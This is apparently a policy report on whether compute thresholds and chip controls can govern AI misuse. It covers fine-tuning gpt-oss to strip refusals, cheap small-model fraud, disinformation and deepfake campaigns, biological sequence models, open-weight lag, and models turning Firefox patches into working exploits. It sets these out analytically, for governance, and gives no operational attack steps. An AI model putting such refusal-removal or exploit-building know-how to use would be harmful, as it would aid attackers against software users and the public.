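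Specialised training barely improved gpt-oss's cybersecurity ability. On professional-level hacking puzzles, the altered model scored slightly higher than the original, but the difference was within the margin of error, and no version of gpt-oss beat o3. Every model failed every exercise in a simulated computer network unless it received hints. The models failed mostly because of general weaknesses, such as managing time badly, misusing tools and abandoning promising approaches, and specialised training did little to correct these.

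The researchers also estimated how far repeated attempts could make up for this. The model would need about 367 tries per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker working on a private machine to find flaws in published software might be able to make that many. Hundreds of failed attempts against a live system would probably attract attention.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the altered model did not reach "High" in either field. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss as released. This comparison may overstate what the release added, because the researchers did not give the other models comparable training and so probably underestimated what an attacker could get from them.

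The study is good evidence about gpt-oss in 2025, especially because OpenAI used its own training methods and staff, but its results aren't an upper limit on what fine-tuning can add. The researchers acknowledged that their training dataset was fairly small, that their tools were simple, and that further pre-training on biology might have added more ability.

The result also can't be assumed to hold for a stronger base model. OpenAI tested whether one particular model could reach a fixed threshold. A better model would start closer to that threshold, and removing its refusals might be enough to reach it. In cybersecurity, the altered model failed largely because the original was poor at long tasks, so a base model that handled them well might gain much more from the same training. Developers therefore have to repeat this kind of test for each substantially stronger release. Davidson and colleagues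 recommend treating any such measurement as a lower bound and taking precautions before a model reaches the level of real concern, since better techniques may appear after the test.

### When specialised models beat general ones

A small specialised model can beat a far larger general one if the general model's pre-training handled the subject badly. Minerva, for example, beat the larger PaLM on harder material. Ordinary text cleaning often strips out mathematical notation, so Minerva's developers rebuilt the data with the notation intact. But on two easier tests, school-level word problems and a broad multiple-choice test of science and mathematics, even the 62-billion-weight Minerva did slightly worse than the 540-billion-weight PaLM.

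Programming suits small models because a computer can check their work. In one experiment that Davidson and colleagues reviewed, language models wrote their own coding puzzles and solutions, a program discarded the solutions that didn't run correctly, and the models trained on the rest. The smallest model gained more from this than it would have from a 22-fold increase in pre-training, although the test allowed 100 attempts per puzzle. In a related experiment, a small model that learned from a larger model's solutions improved its score from 7.5% to 38.2% when a program had checked the solutions, but only to 21.5% when they were unchecked.

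General models do better than specialised ones when a task needs broad knowledge or many steps that depend on earlier ones. For instance, OpenAI's altered version of gpt-oss mostly performed worse than o3, even after specialised training with methods few attackers could match.

Many of these comparisons were also uneven, because the large general model received no specialised training. Anyone who has the larger model can specialise it too, and larger models often benefit more. Small versions of Toolformer, for instance, struggled to learn to use tools. PaLM dates from 2022 and o3 from 2025, so these results don't show how often a small specialised model would beat a leading general model of 2026. Still, they make it unsafe to assume that the model with the most training compute is the most capable at every dangerous task.

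### How much depends on the base model

How much a model gains from reinforcement learning depends on how often the base model already succeeds. If it solves a problem on 0.2% of attempts, a group of eight attempts contains at least one success only 1.6% of the time. If it solves the problem on 10% of attempts, that rises to 57%. A somewhat better base model can therefore learn from problems from which a weaker one would learn almost nothing, so the same cheap training improves it much more. Epoch AI likewise attributes the large gains from reasoning training partly to the strength of the base models.

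Distillation reduces this dependence, because a weak student can learn solutions that it would rarely have found alone. But in these experiments the solutions came from a stronger model that somebody had to train first. A small student may also be unable to learn everything its teacher can do.

Large training runs still matter, because nobody in these studies turned a weak model into a leading general one through cheap adaptation alone. A rule that delays the first very capable model also delays the models that others could make from it. Once the weights are public, however, the rule no longer limits the abilities people can get from them, and tests of the released version may miss abilities that appear only after adaptation or hundreds of attempts.

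This assessment could change if much longer reinforcement learning turns out to produce new abilities reliably, which is still in dispute. But if that requires about as much training as a leading developer does, the adaptation will no longer be cheap, and compute controls may be able to detect it.

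## Can small specialised models do serious harm below every compute threshold?

Small models can already do much of the routine work of fraud and disinformation, and developers can train them with far less compute than any general threshold. Small biological models might contribute to rarer and much larger harms, although nobody has shown that one could cause a catastrophe without skilled users and a laboratory. The difference matters because governments set compute thresholds mainly to guard against catastrophes.

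### How quickly models shrink

In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) argues in detail that rules on large models miss small ones. Puri, a researcher at the US policy institute RAND, calls a model "low-compute" if it has fewer than 30 billion weights. By the 6ND formula, a model with 30 billion weights would need to train on about 56 trillion tokens to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

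Hugging Face ran a public leaderboard of open models' scores on six tests, including mathematics, graduate-level science and following instructions. Puri averaged the six scores for each of more than 5,000 models. Puri then took all the models that had beaten a given average by a certain date and found the size that separated the smallest quarter from the rest. For an average of 35%, this size fell about tenfold in a year. It also fell substantially for the other averages Puri tried, from 30% to 50%.

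Part of this decline may come from how Puri measured it. When a popular small model passes 35%, people upload fine-tuned versions of it, and these lower the size of the smallest quarter even if no other small model has improved. Developers may also tune models to the tests, and Puri accepts that high scores don't necessarily mean a model is useful.

Experiments with people provide more direct evidence. Puri cites one in which open models with only 7 billion weights were about as politically persuasive as many larger ones. In two others, people recognised fake images and synthetic speech from small models only about 60% of the time, when guessing would be right half the time. The evidence on phishing, which uses deceptive messages to get money or passwords, is weaker because it comes from Claude 3.5, a closed model. Puri argues that open models with fewer than 32 billion weights have since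 overtaken Claude 3.5 in a ranking based on users' votes.

### Simulating harmful campaigns

Puri then estimated the computing power needed for four kinds of campaign, using real cases to set the scale:

- **Phishing:** about ten emails to each of 1,000 employees, based on a 2015 fraud that cost the network-equipment company Ubiquiti more than $46 million.
- **Disinformation:** about 65,000 posts in two weeks, based on a network of 13,000 automated Twitter accounts around the Brexit referendum.
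- **Voice cloning:** a live telephone scam in which the software has to understand the victim, compose an answer and speak it within one or two seconds.
- **Deepfakes:** about 100,000 fake nude images for use in extortion.

To get the estimates, Puri ran small text, speech and image models on an Nvidia V100, a data-centre chip from 2017, and measured how much processing and memory traffic they used. The simulations varied model size, message length and campaign duration. Puri multiplied the upper estimates by ten to allow for steps the simulations left out, such as researching the victims.

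A single V100 or Apple M2 Ultra, neither of which was under US export controls, could cover much of the estimated range for every campaign. Ten V100s would exceed the upper estimates for all four campaigns, and Puri says they would cost a few thousand dollars second-hand.

A rough calculation for the disinformation campaign also gives a very low cost. The largest version has 100,000 posts of 100 tokens each, written by a model with 30 billion weights. At two operations per weight per token, writing them takes

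2 × (3 × 10^10) × 10^7 = 6 × 10^17 FLOP.

An H100 running at 40% of full speed would finish in about 25 minutes, for less than $2 at October 2026 rental prices. Chips usually generate text less efficiently than this, but even ten times the cost would be trivial.

The simulations show that small models could produce enough material for these campaigns, but not that the material would deceive anyone. Puri acknowledges that nobody has fully proved that models under 30 billion weights could carry out the campaigns successfully. The original phishing fraud and the Twitter campaign took place before modern language models existed, so a shortage of computing power did not limit them. The attackers needed email or Twitter accounts, and the phishing simulation assumes they already have these. Generating text with a model saves an attacker writing time, but the study doesn't estimate how many more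 attacks would follow.

### Why lowering the limits would catch legitimate users

Puri estimated the compute needed for five ordinary academic and commercial tasks, and reports that every one needed more than any of the harmful campaigns. Lowering compute limits enough to stop the campaigns would therefore affect legitimate users first.

The study's own figures support a slightly weaker conclusion. The table gives Puri's estimates for the ordinary tasks. The phishing and disinformation rows use the formula above with the model sizes and message lengths from Puri's simulations, and count only the text the model writes.

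| Activity | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Transcribing a day's calls at a 20-person call centre | 10^13–10^14 |
| Checking a day's email for phishing at a 1,000-person organisation | 10^14–10^15 |
| Phishing campaign | 10^15–7.5 × 10^17 |
| Disinformation campaign | 10^16–6 × 10^17 |
| Recognising objects during four hours of autonomous driving | 10^16–10^17 |
| Predicting the structures of 559 proteins | 10^17–10^18 |
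| Training a system that recommends advertisements | 10^18–10^19 |

On these figures, the two campaigns need more compute than the call centre and at least as much as the email check. But the email figure is probably too low. Puri assumes 1,000 employees with 100 emails each and 100 tokens per email, which makes 10 million tokens, whereas the study's appendix gives 800,000. Using 10 million raises the email estimate to about 10^16 FLOP, within the range of both campaigns.

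Harmful and legitimate uses therefore overlap in how much compute they need, so no compute limit could separate them. A limit low enough to catch the smallest disinformation campaign would also catch a few hours of autonomous driving and a modest biology project. Puri's objection to lower limits still holds, even though some legitimate users need less compute than the campaigns do.

The comparison is about running models, so it applies most directly to proposals for monitoring the use of chips or cloud services. Legal thresholds are based on training compute, and lowering them creates a similar problem. Training a model with 7 billion weights on two trillion tokens takes about 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the EU's threshold. That would cost roughly $160,000 to $210,000 on this report's earlier assumptions about chip speed and price. A threshold low enough to cover such a model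 would also apply to some university groups and start-ups, and to many models that pose no unusual risk.

### Why general thresholds miss biological models

Biologists write DNA and proteins as strings of letters, and a biological sequence model learns patterns in those strings much as a language model learns patterns in text. Some of these models predict a protein's shape or function, and others propose new sequences, such as for a drug. The worry is that someone could use the same abilities to make a pathogen or toxin more dangerous.

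These models fall below general compute thresholds because they are small. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models used in biology released since September 2024, including general language models. Most have between tens of millions and a few billion weights. Epoch AI could estimate training compute for only a small subset, and the estimates ranged from 10^17 to 10^24 FLOP, the highest being a tenth of the EU's threshold.

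Compute may also be a poorer guide to ability in biology than in language. *GENERator* (2025), which describes a model trained on DNA, points to evidence that biological sequence models don't improve consistently as they get larger. A larger model may learn statistical patterns that have no biological function. Epoch AI likewise thinks that data quality and availability limit progress more than compute does, and that compute may matter even less for abilities useful in misuse.

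But scale does help some models. Epoch AI's earlier report, *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, found that protein language models had benefited greatly from more weights and compute. One of them, xTrimoPGLM-100B, outperformed smaller models on most tests. A separate threshold for biological models therefore has some use, but it is likely to miss some capable models and include some harmless ones.

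### The 10^23 threshold

The 10^23 threshold in the 2023 US order, Executive Order 14110, applied to models trained on "primarily biological sequence data". Companies that exceeded it had to report on their safety testing and cybersecurity. Under the same speed and price assumptions as before, renting the chips for a training run at the threshold would now cost about $190,000 to $250,000.

Few models exceeded the threshold of 10^23 operations. The clearest case was xTrimoPGLM-100B, which had 100 billion weights and was trained on one trillion tokens. The standard estimate of six operations per weight per token puts its training compute at 6 × 10^23 operations, six times the threshold. But its developers, Tsinghua University and BioMap, were based in China, where a US reporting rule would have had little practical effect. More than a dozen other models were within a factor of ten of the threshold.

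Epoch AI also pointed out that the word "primarily" left a gap in the rule. Galactica-120B, a language model trained partly on biological databases, used more than 10^23 operations, but most of its training data was not biological, so it probably fell outside the rule. A general model trained with 10^25 operations could in principle learn from every known protein sequence and still be exempt, because those sequences would be a minority of its data. Someone could also fine-tune a general model on biology. Epoch AI's example is a LLaMA model with 7 billion weights, fine-tuned on instructions about proteins.

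It was unclear how quickly more models would reach the threshold. Epoch AI found that the compute used to train biological sequence models had grown eight- to tenfold a year for six years. At that rate, many would have passed the threshold within a year or two. But Epoch AI's *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* describes rapid growth from 2017 to 2021 and slower growth afterwards.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the threshold had been tested much. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) describes the current US rules. A July 2026 White House policy restricts some dangerous laboratory research, including work that begins with a computer-generated design. It doesn't prohibit purely computational research, such as developing biological models, unless a country or organisation of concern is involved. A November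 2026 policy on screening synthetic DNA orders places duties on suppliers and their customers, but not necessarily on model developers.

### How open and protected are biological models?

RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, have tried to rank AI-enabled biological tools by the harm they could do if misused. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) reports that the researchers found 1,131 tools from 76 countries and assessed 57 advanced ones more closely. Many could be developed with modest computing power and public data.

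RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of the 57 tools "Red", for high concern, and another 15 "Amber", meaning they needed case-by-case follow-up. Some of the Red tools could predict mutations that might help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity. More than 60% of the Red tools were open source. These proportions don't apply to all 1,131 tools, because the researchers deliberately picked some of the most advanced. Zakaria calls for urgent testing of the highest-priority tools, so the ratings are better evidence of which tools to examine than of what an attacker could do with them.

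In Epoch AI's survey, only 23% of the models had published weights, but 58% had published code for running them and 46% had published their training data. 3.8% were available only through an API. Only 3.2% had any documented safeguards, and more than half of those were leading general language models. Excluding leading general language models, 1.4% had safeguards. Many biological models perform harmless tasks and probably need no safeguards, so the lack of safeguards doesn't mean nearly all of them are dangerous.

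Few safeguards are available for a sequence model that could be misused. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) explains that a language model can learn to refuse to help make a weapon, but a sequence model can't infer its user's intent and so can't refuse. Most of the protection therefore has to come from outside the model. Some developers leave dangerous sequences out of the training data, but if the weights are public, others can fine-tune the model on those sequences and restore the missing ability. Fine-tuning is already common in the field. Epoch AI found that 253 of the 1,196 models were built from an existing one, most often from the ESM-2 family of protein models.

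NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological security, proposes regulating access by risk instead of by compute. Its framework would assign each biological AI tool a risk level, offer different levels of access and check that users had a legitimate purpose. Such a system could cover a dangerous model of any size, but somebody would have to assess each one. It also couldn't restrict access to models whose weights are already public.

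### Does harm from small models mean that compute controls fail?

*Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) argues that small, hidden and decentralised models challenge what it calls the "Big Compute" approach to governance. Puri's simulations seem to support this. But harm from small models counts as a failure of compute controls only if the controls were meant to prevent it.

Each incident of fraud does limited damage, but fraud is common and the total can be huge. Puri cites an FBI figure of $2.9 billion for US losses to business email fraud in 2023, which includes scams that didn't use AI. Banks and police can learn from each case, and a measure that prevented half of the losses would be valuable even if thousands of attacks still succeeded. A single engineered pandemic, by contrast, could kill millions of people before anyone could learn from it.

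The US order set its thresholds mainly to cover models that could pose serious risks to national security or public health, such as by helping non-experts make biological weapons. It dealt with deepfakes in separate provisions that did not depend on training compute. The EU's threshold similarly concerns "systemic risk", meaning serious effects that can spread widely. Cheap voice scams reveal a gap in regulation, but they are weak evidence of whether compute thresholds reduce the risk of a catastrophe.

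Some harms don't fit neatly into either group. OpenAI's 2026 risk framework covers harmful manipulation alongside biological and cyber risks, and a disinformation campaign might affect a whole country. Puri argues that such a campaign needn't be large, since many people think the 65,000 posts about Brexit influenced the referendum. We can't tell from the number of posts whether they changed any votes. Puri accepts, however, that limits on compute could restrain harms that grow with the amount of compute used, such as mass surveillance.

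The case that small specialised models can do serious harm is strongest for biology, where the possible harm is catastrophic and the models are small. It is uncertain how much these models add to the danger. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a report by the US National Academies, found that biological models had limited ability to predict how pathogens cause disease. The Congressional Research Service notes that a computer-generated design may not work and that someone has to make and test it. But Zakaria describes an experiment in which AI-designed viruses infected and killed bacteria. The viruses were no threat to people, but the experiment showed that a model could design a working virus.

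Large general models may make these tools more dangerous by helping people to use them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an industry body for leading AI developers, warns that AI agents could choose suitable tools, operate them and interpret the results for people without specialist training. Agents might also recreate restricted tools from published research. The brief is preliminary and relies largely on expert opinion, but SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* reports that successive generations of general models have scored higher on tests of biological ability, including help with laboratory problems.

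If non-experts need a large model to use a small biological one, controls on the large model still offer some protection even when the biological model is freely available. These controls would do much less to stop a state programme or a trained biologist who can use the tools without help. They would lose much of their value once an open model small enough to run privately could give non-experts the same help. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) concludes that export controls and similar measures can delay the spread of a technology but may not contain it permanently.

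## How long does it take a controlled ability to become cheap?

If controls can only delay the spread of a dangerous ability, their value depends on how long the delay lasts. In 2026, the best open-weight models have typically matched what closed models could do four to eight months earlier. The compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls about threefold a year by the lowest current estimate, and perhaps much faster. A few months may be long enough to fix hundreds of flaws in a web browser, but many other defences take longer.

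### Who gets an ability first

Training gets cheaper because chips improve and because researchers find algorithms that need fewer operations. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, combine the two in one relationship,

p = f(i),

where i is the money spent on training compute and p is the performance of the resulting model. As efficiency improves, f rises. Any given performance then costs less, so more people can afford it, which is the access effect. Any given budget also buys more performance, which is the performance effect, and it lets the developers with the largest budgets reach abilities that no model had before.

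The access effect can be very large. Training a model to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. That is at least a 200-fold fall in four years, or nearly fourfold a year.

Pilz and colleagues illustrate the two effects with a large AI company, a smaller firm and an individual, none of whom can yet afford to train a model with some ability X. As efficiency improves, the large company can afford it first, then the smaller firm, and finally the individual. By then the large company has a much better model. New dangers should therefore usually appear first among a few large developers, where a regulator can look for them, and those developers can use their better models to defend against people who have only just reached X. Pilz and colleagues conclude that overseeing large developers helps with the most severe risks "at least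 for a time".

The leaders' advantage shrinks when better performance stops being useful. Programs have read handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so spending more now improves the results very little. If scam emails are already about as convincing as they can be, a defender gains little from a model that writes better ones. In other areas, leaders have extended their advantage by spending more. GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. This higher spending does not slow the access effect.

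The example also assumes that everyone has to train their own model. If the large company publishes its weights, the smaller firm and the individual get ability X on the same day.

### How fast does the compute requirement fall?

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At a factor of 3, matching this year's model would take a third as much compute next year. The range is wide partly because the estimates measure different things.

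The lowest figure, about 3, comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. They used more than 200 evaluations of how well language models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text from standard collections, and separated the effect of extra compute from that of better algorithms. Their 95% confidence interval corresponds to an annual factor of roughly 2 to 5. Text prediction mainly reflects pre-training, so this method largely misses gains from reasoning training and other later stages.

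Epoch AI's December 2025 estimate of about 6 is based on benchmark scores, which do reflect those later stages. But these scores also rise when developers tune their models to the tests, and outsiders often have to guess how much compute went into a closed model.

In the same month, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett works, estimated catch-up progress, the fall in compute needed to match an ability that another model already has, at a factor of 16 to 60. Followers have an easier task than pioneers because they know the goal is reachable, can copy published methods, and can train on text written by stronger models.

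Catch-up progress is difficult to measure. For example, Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic used 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP to train Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Three months later, DeepSeek released an updated R1 that scored almost the same on Epoch AI's index of general ability, with an estimated 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP, about an eighth as much. If the compute needed fell eightfold every three months, it would fall by a factor of several thousand a year, which isn't believable. DeepSeek was probably already getting more out of its compute than Anthropic was, at least on the abilities in the index. Comparing a leader with a follower therefore mixes progress over time with existing differences between developers. The comparison still matters for regulation, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and the updated R1 is below it.

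### From a rate to a date

If the compute requirement starts at C and falls by a factor of g each year, after t years it is C / g^t. For a k-fold fall this must equal C / k, so g^t = k and

t = ln k / ln g.

For a tenfold fall at 3 times a year, t = 2.303 / 1.099, or about 2.1 years.

| Fall in required compute | g = 3 | g = 6 | g = 16 | g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 2.1 years | 1.3 years | 0.8 years | 0.6 years |
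| 100-fold | 4.2 years | 2.6 years | 1.7 years | 1.1 years |
| 1,000-fold | 6.3 years | 3.9 years | 2.5 years | 1.7 years |

The compute needed for an ability that first takes 10^26 FLOP would therefore fall to the EU's threshold in seven months to two years. After that, developers could train models with the same ability without crossing the threshold. Regulators could lower it to compensate, but Barnett points out that it would also become possible to train such models on small clusters that nobody monitors. He thinks governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer chip were ever enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

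One H100 running at 40% of full speed for a year performs about 1.25 × 10^22 FLOP, an 800th of the EU's threshold. If the compute needed for an ability falls by a factor of 3 each year, then in about 6 years that chip could supply enough in a year for an ability that takes 10^25 FLOP today. The wait would be just under 4 years at a factor of 6, and 1.6 years at a factor of 60. These are rough illustrations, since an 800-fold fall is a long way to extrapolate from a few years of data.

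The dollar cost falls somewhat faster than the table shows, because chips are also improving. Pilz and colleagues cite a finding that AI chips' computing power per dollar doubles about every two years. At an algorithmic factor of 3, this shortens the time for a tenfold fall in cost from 2.1 years to 1.6.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Most people who want an ability only need to wait until a developer publishes a model that has it, not until they can afford to train one themselves. The open-weight lag is the time between a closed model reaching an ability and an open-weight model matching it. Several groups measured this lag in 2026.

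Epoch AI combined many benchmarks into a single index. For each day from January 1 to May 28, it took the best open-weight model available and calculated how far back in time one had to go to find leading closed models that were not clearly better.

In July, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which tested cyber ability on 70 short tasks and several simulated networks. An attack on one of these networks takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete.

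The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used a mix of public and private tests to evaluate DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and then GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). Epoch AI later measured the cyber ability of GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, and lists the result in *Open-weight models*.

| Measured by | Open-weight model | What the tests covered | Lag |
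|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May | best available each day | general ability | 4 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | general ability | about 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | general ability | about 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | cyber | about 4 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | short cyber tasks | 5 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | simulated network attack | nearly 7 months |
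| Epoch AI, October | GLM-5.3 | cyber | 6–7 months |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On the public GPQA Diamond test, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 91% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 95%. On a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. The gap is smaller on GPQA partly because both models are close to the maximum score, and partly because developers can tune a model to a public test but not to one they have never seen. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also warns that some private tests may overstate the gap, because they run open models through outside hosting companies whose versions may perform worse than the original.

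The estimated lag also depends on how "matching" is defined. Epoch AI counted an open-weight model as matching a closed one if it beat the closed model in at least 5% of simulated re-runs of the data. When it required the open-weight model to have the higher score outright, the average lag grew from four months to six. Epoch AI also averages the lag over every day, including weeks when no new open-weight model appears, whereas CAISI and AISI date the lag from a model's release.

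It isn't clear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months on cyber tasks for models released between January and September 2025, so its figures show the gap narrowing. On Epoch AI's general index, the gap widened slightly, from an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025 to four in 2026. Epoch AI's October figure of six to seven months for GLM-5.3 comes from different tests, so it doesn't contradict AISI's narrower gap for GLM-5.2.

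All these figures measure past lags, so we can't use them to predict when an open-weight model will match today's best closed one. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another general index, matching a closed model from only 3.4 months earlier. But the leading closed model at the time, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, already scored 60. AISI gives a similar warning about two closed models from April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had recorded. A four-month lag behind February's closed models doesn't mean that open-weight models would match April's by August.

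The measured lag between Chinese and US models depends on the test. The National Law Review reports that in July, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, became the first Chinese model to top a major coding leaderboard, ahead of Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. But when AISI and CAISI jointly tested it on offensive cyber tasks, it beat GLM-5.2 and still trailed the leading US models by a wide margin, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 followed in August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that, in Z.ai's own results, GLM-5.3 beat both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on one test of finding known security flaws. Z.ai had trained it specifically for such work. On that test alone, the lag would be zero, compared with the six to seven months that Epoch AI found across its cyber index.

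A lag of four to eight months is surprisingly short if compute requirements fall only threefold a year. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek V4 Pro took about 10^25 FLOP to train and that GPT-5, a closed model from August 2025, took nearly seven times as much, although the GPT-5 figure is speculative. Compute requirements falling threefold a year would take about 21 months to fall sevenfold. Open-weight developers are catching up at a rate closer to MIRI's, and distillation from closed models may be part of the reason.

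Published weights can be expensive to run because the largest models need several data-centre chips. But Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched leading models within a year. Renting access to a model is already cheap. At the developers' advertised prices, one long run of AISI's simulated network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although DeepSeek's model didn't get as far.

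### Is a few months long enough to prepare?

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls this delay an "adaptation buffer". The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *Helen Toner* describes it as the time between the first demonstration of an ability and its wide availability. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner argues that using these buffers well is more realistic and less authoritarian than trying to keep an ability from spreading at all. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had already proposed adaptation as a complement to controls, defining it as reducing the harm expected from an ability that has spread to a given extent.

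Whether a buffer is long enough depends on the defence. If work starts s months after the ability first appears and takes D months, it finishes in time only if

s + D ≤ L,

where L is the length of the buffer. With a six-month buffer, defenders who take two months to notice the danger have four months left to deal with it.

Software patching shows that a buffer of four to seven months is long enough for a great deal of repair work. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had access to Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic did not release to the public. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits more capable models and better techniques for directing them.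 Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* concludes that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively". We can't tell from the number of fixes how many serious flaws remain.

A fix only protects people who install it, and installation is harder to speed up. Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after it ships a fix, because some users are slow to update. But attackers can learn from the fix itself where the flaw was. Anthropic tried Mythos Preview on 18 recent Firefox patches, and the model built working attacks from eight of them without human help. From 21 patches to the core of Windows, and without the source code, it built eight attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine.

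Open-weight models can now do similar work. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox fixes into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla had published these fixes in its code but not yet delivered them to users. Z.ai had planned to publish the model's weights at the end of August, less than five months after Mythos Preview appeared. This gap doesn't measure the lag, because the Anthropic and Epoch AI experiments weren't identical, but it is consistent with the table.

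The buffer therefore gave Mozilla time to clear a backlog of old flaws, but it doesn't protect users from attacks built from new fixes. Each new fix starts another race between attackers and users, which lasts days or weeks rather than months. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, but a delay that short does little for users who take months to update. Even a longer buffer wouldn't help machines that never receive updates.

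Defending against biological threats is likely to be harder still. New vaccines and disease-monitoring systems need trials, factories and staff, which usually take far longer than six months to organise. A better model may not make up for the delay. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a toxin that somebody designed with a weaker one.

Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that progress in open-weight models has made the dispute over access to Mythos pointless. He is probably right that restrictions won't keep such abilities from attackers for long. But Mozilla made its 423 fixes while the public had no access to Mythos Preview. If everyone had received the model on the same day as Mozilla, attackers would have had the same tool when that work began.

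## What can chip controls still reach?

Chip controls can still limit who trains leading models and who runs models for millions of users. They can't stop someone from fine-tuning a downloaded model, because this takes so little computing power that any rule covering it would also cover many ordinary customers.

### How much can a small cluster do?

The strictest proposal so far comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They would ban anyone from running more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. At 40% of full speed for 30 days, 16 H100s deliver

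16 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 × (2.59 × 10^6) ≈ 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP.

This is about 1/600 of the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which the cluster would take 50 years to reach. But it is about 1,700 times the 9.6 × 10^18 FLOP used by the small fine-tuning job in the earlier example.

To catch that one job, a regulator would have to monitor everyone who uses a single H100 for seven hours. Even that wouldn't be enough, since a chip a tenth as fast, such as a good gaming card, could do the same number of operations in under three days. As with the workloads Puri measured, the regulator also couldn't tell from the number of operations what they were for, because generating 150 million tokens with the same 32-billion-weight model takes as much computing as the fine-tuning job. The regulator would have to inspect what each customer's programs were doing and then judge whether the training data were harmful.

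The table converts three controls into H100s and shows what that many chips can do in 30 days at 40% of full speed.

| Control | H100s | FLOP in 30 days | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US reporting of large clusters | about 101,000 | 1.0 × 10^26 | ended January 2025 |
| US licences for remote access | about 758 | 7.8 × 10^23 | in force, for customers based in China and other restricted countries |
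| Cluster limit proposed by Scher and colleagues | 16 | 1.6 × 10^22 | proposal only |
| For comparison, a single chip | 1 | 1.0 × 10^21 | no general control |

### Export controls on chips and on renting them

US policy on selling chips to China has changed several times since 2022. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, but the Trump administration announced four months later that it would not enforce the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, had presumed that it would refuse applications to sell certain advanced chips to China. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it considers these applications case by case. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*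 (2026) lists Nvidia's H200 among the eligible chips. Exporters must show that US customers have enough supply, get the chips tested in the United States, and check who will use them, including remotely.

BIS has been stricter about Chinese companies abroad. In May 2026 it confirmed that exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to foreign subsidiaries of companies headquartered in China, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

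These rules still left Chinese companies free to rent the chips they couldn't buy. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reported in May that such rentals were legal even in data centres inside the United States. It found that at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities had sought restricted US technology through cloud services in other countries.

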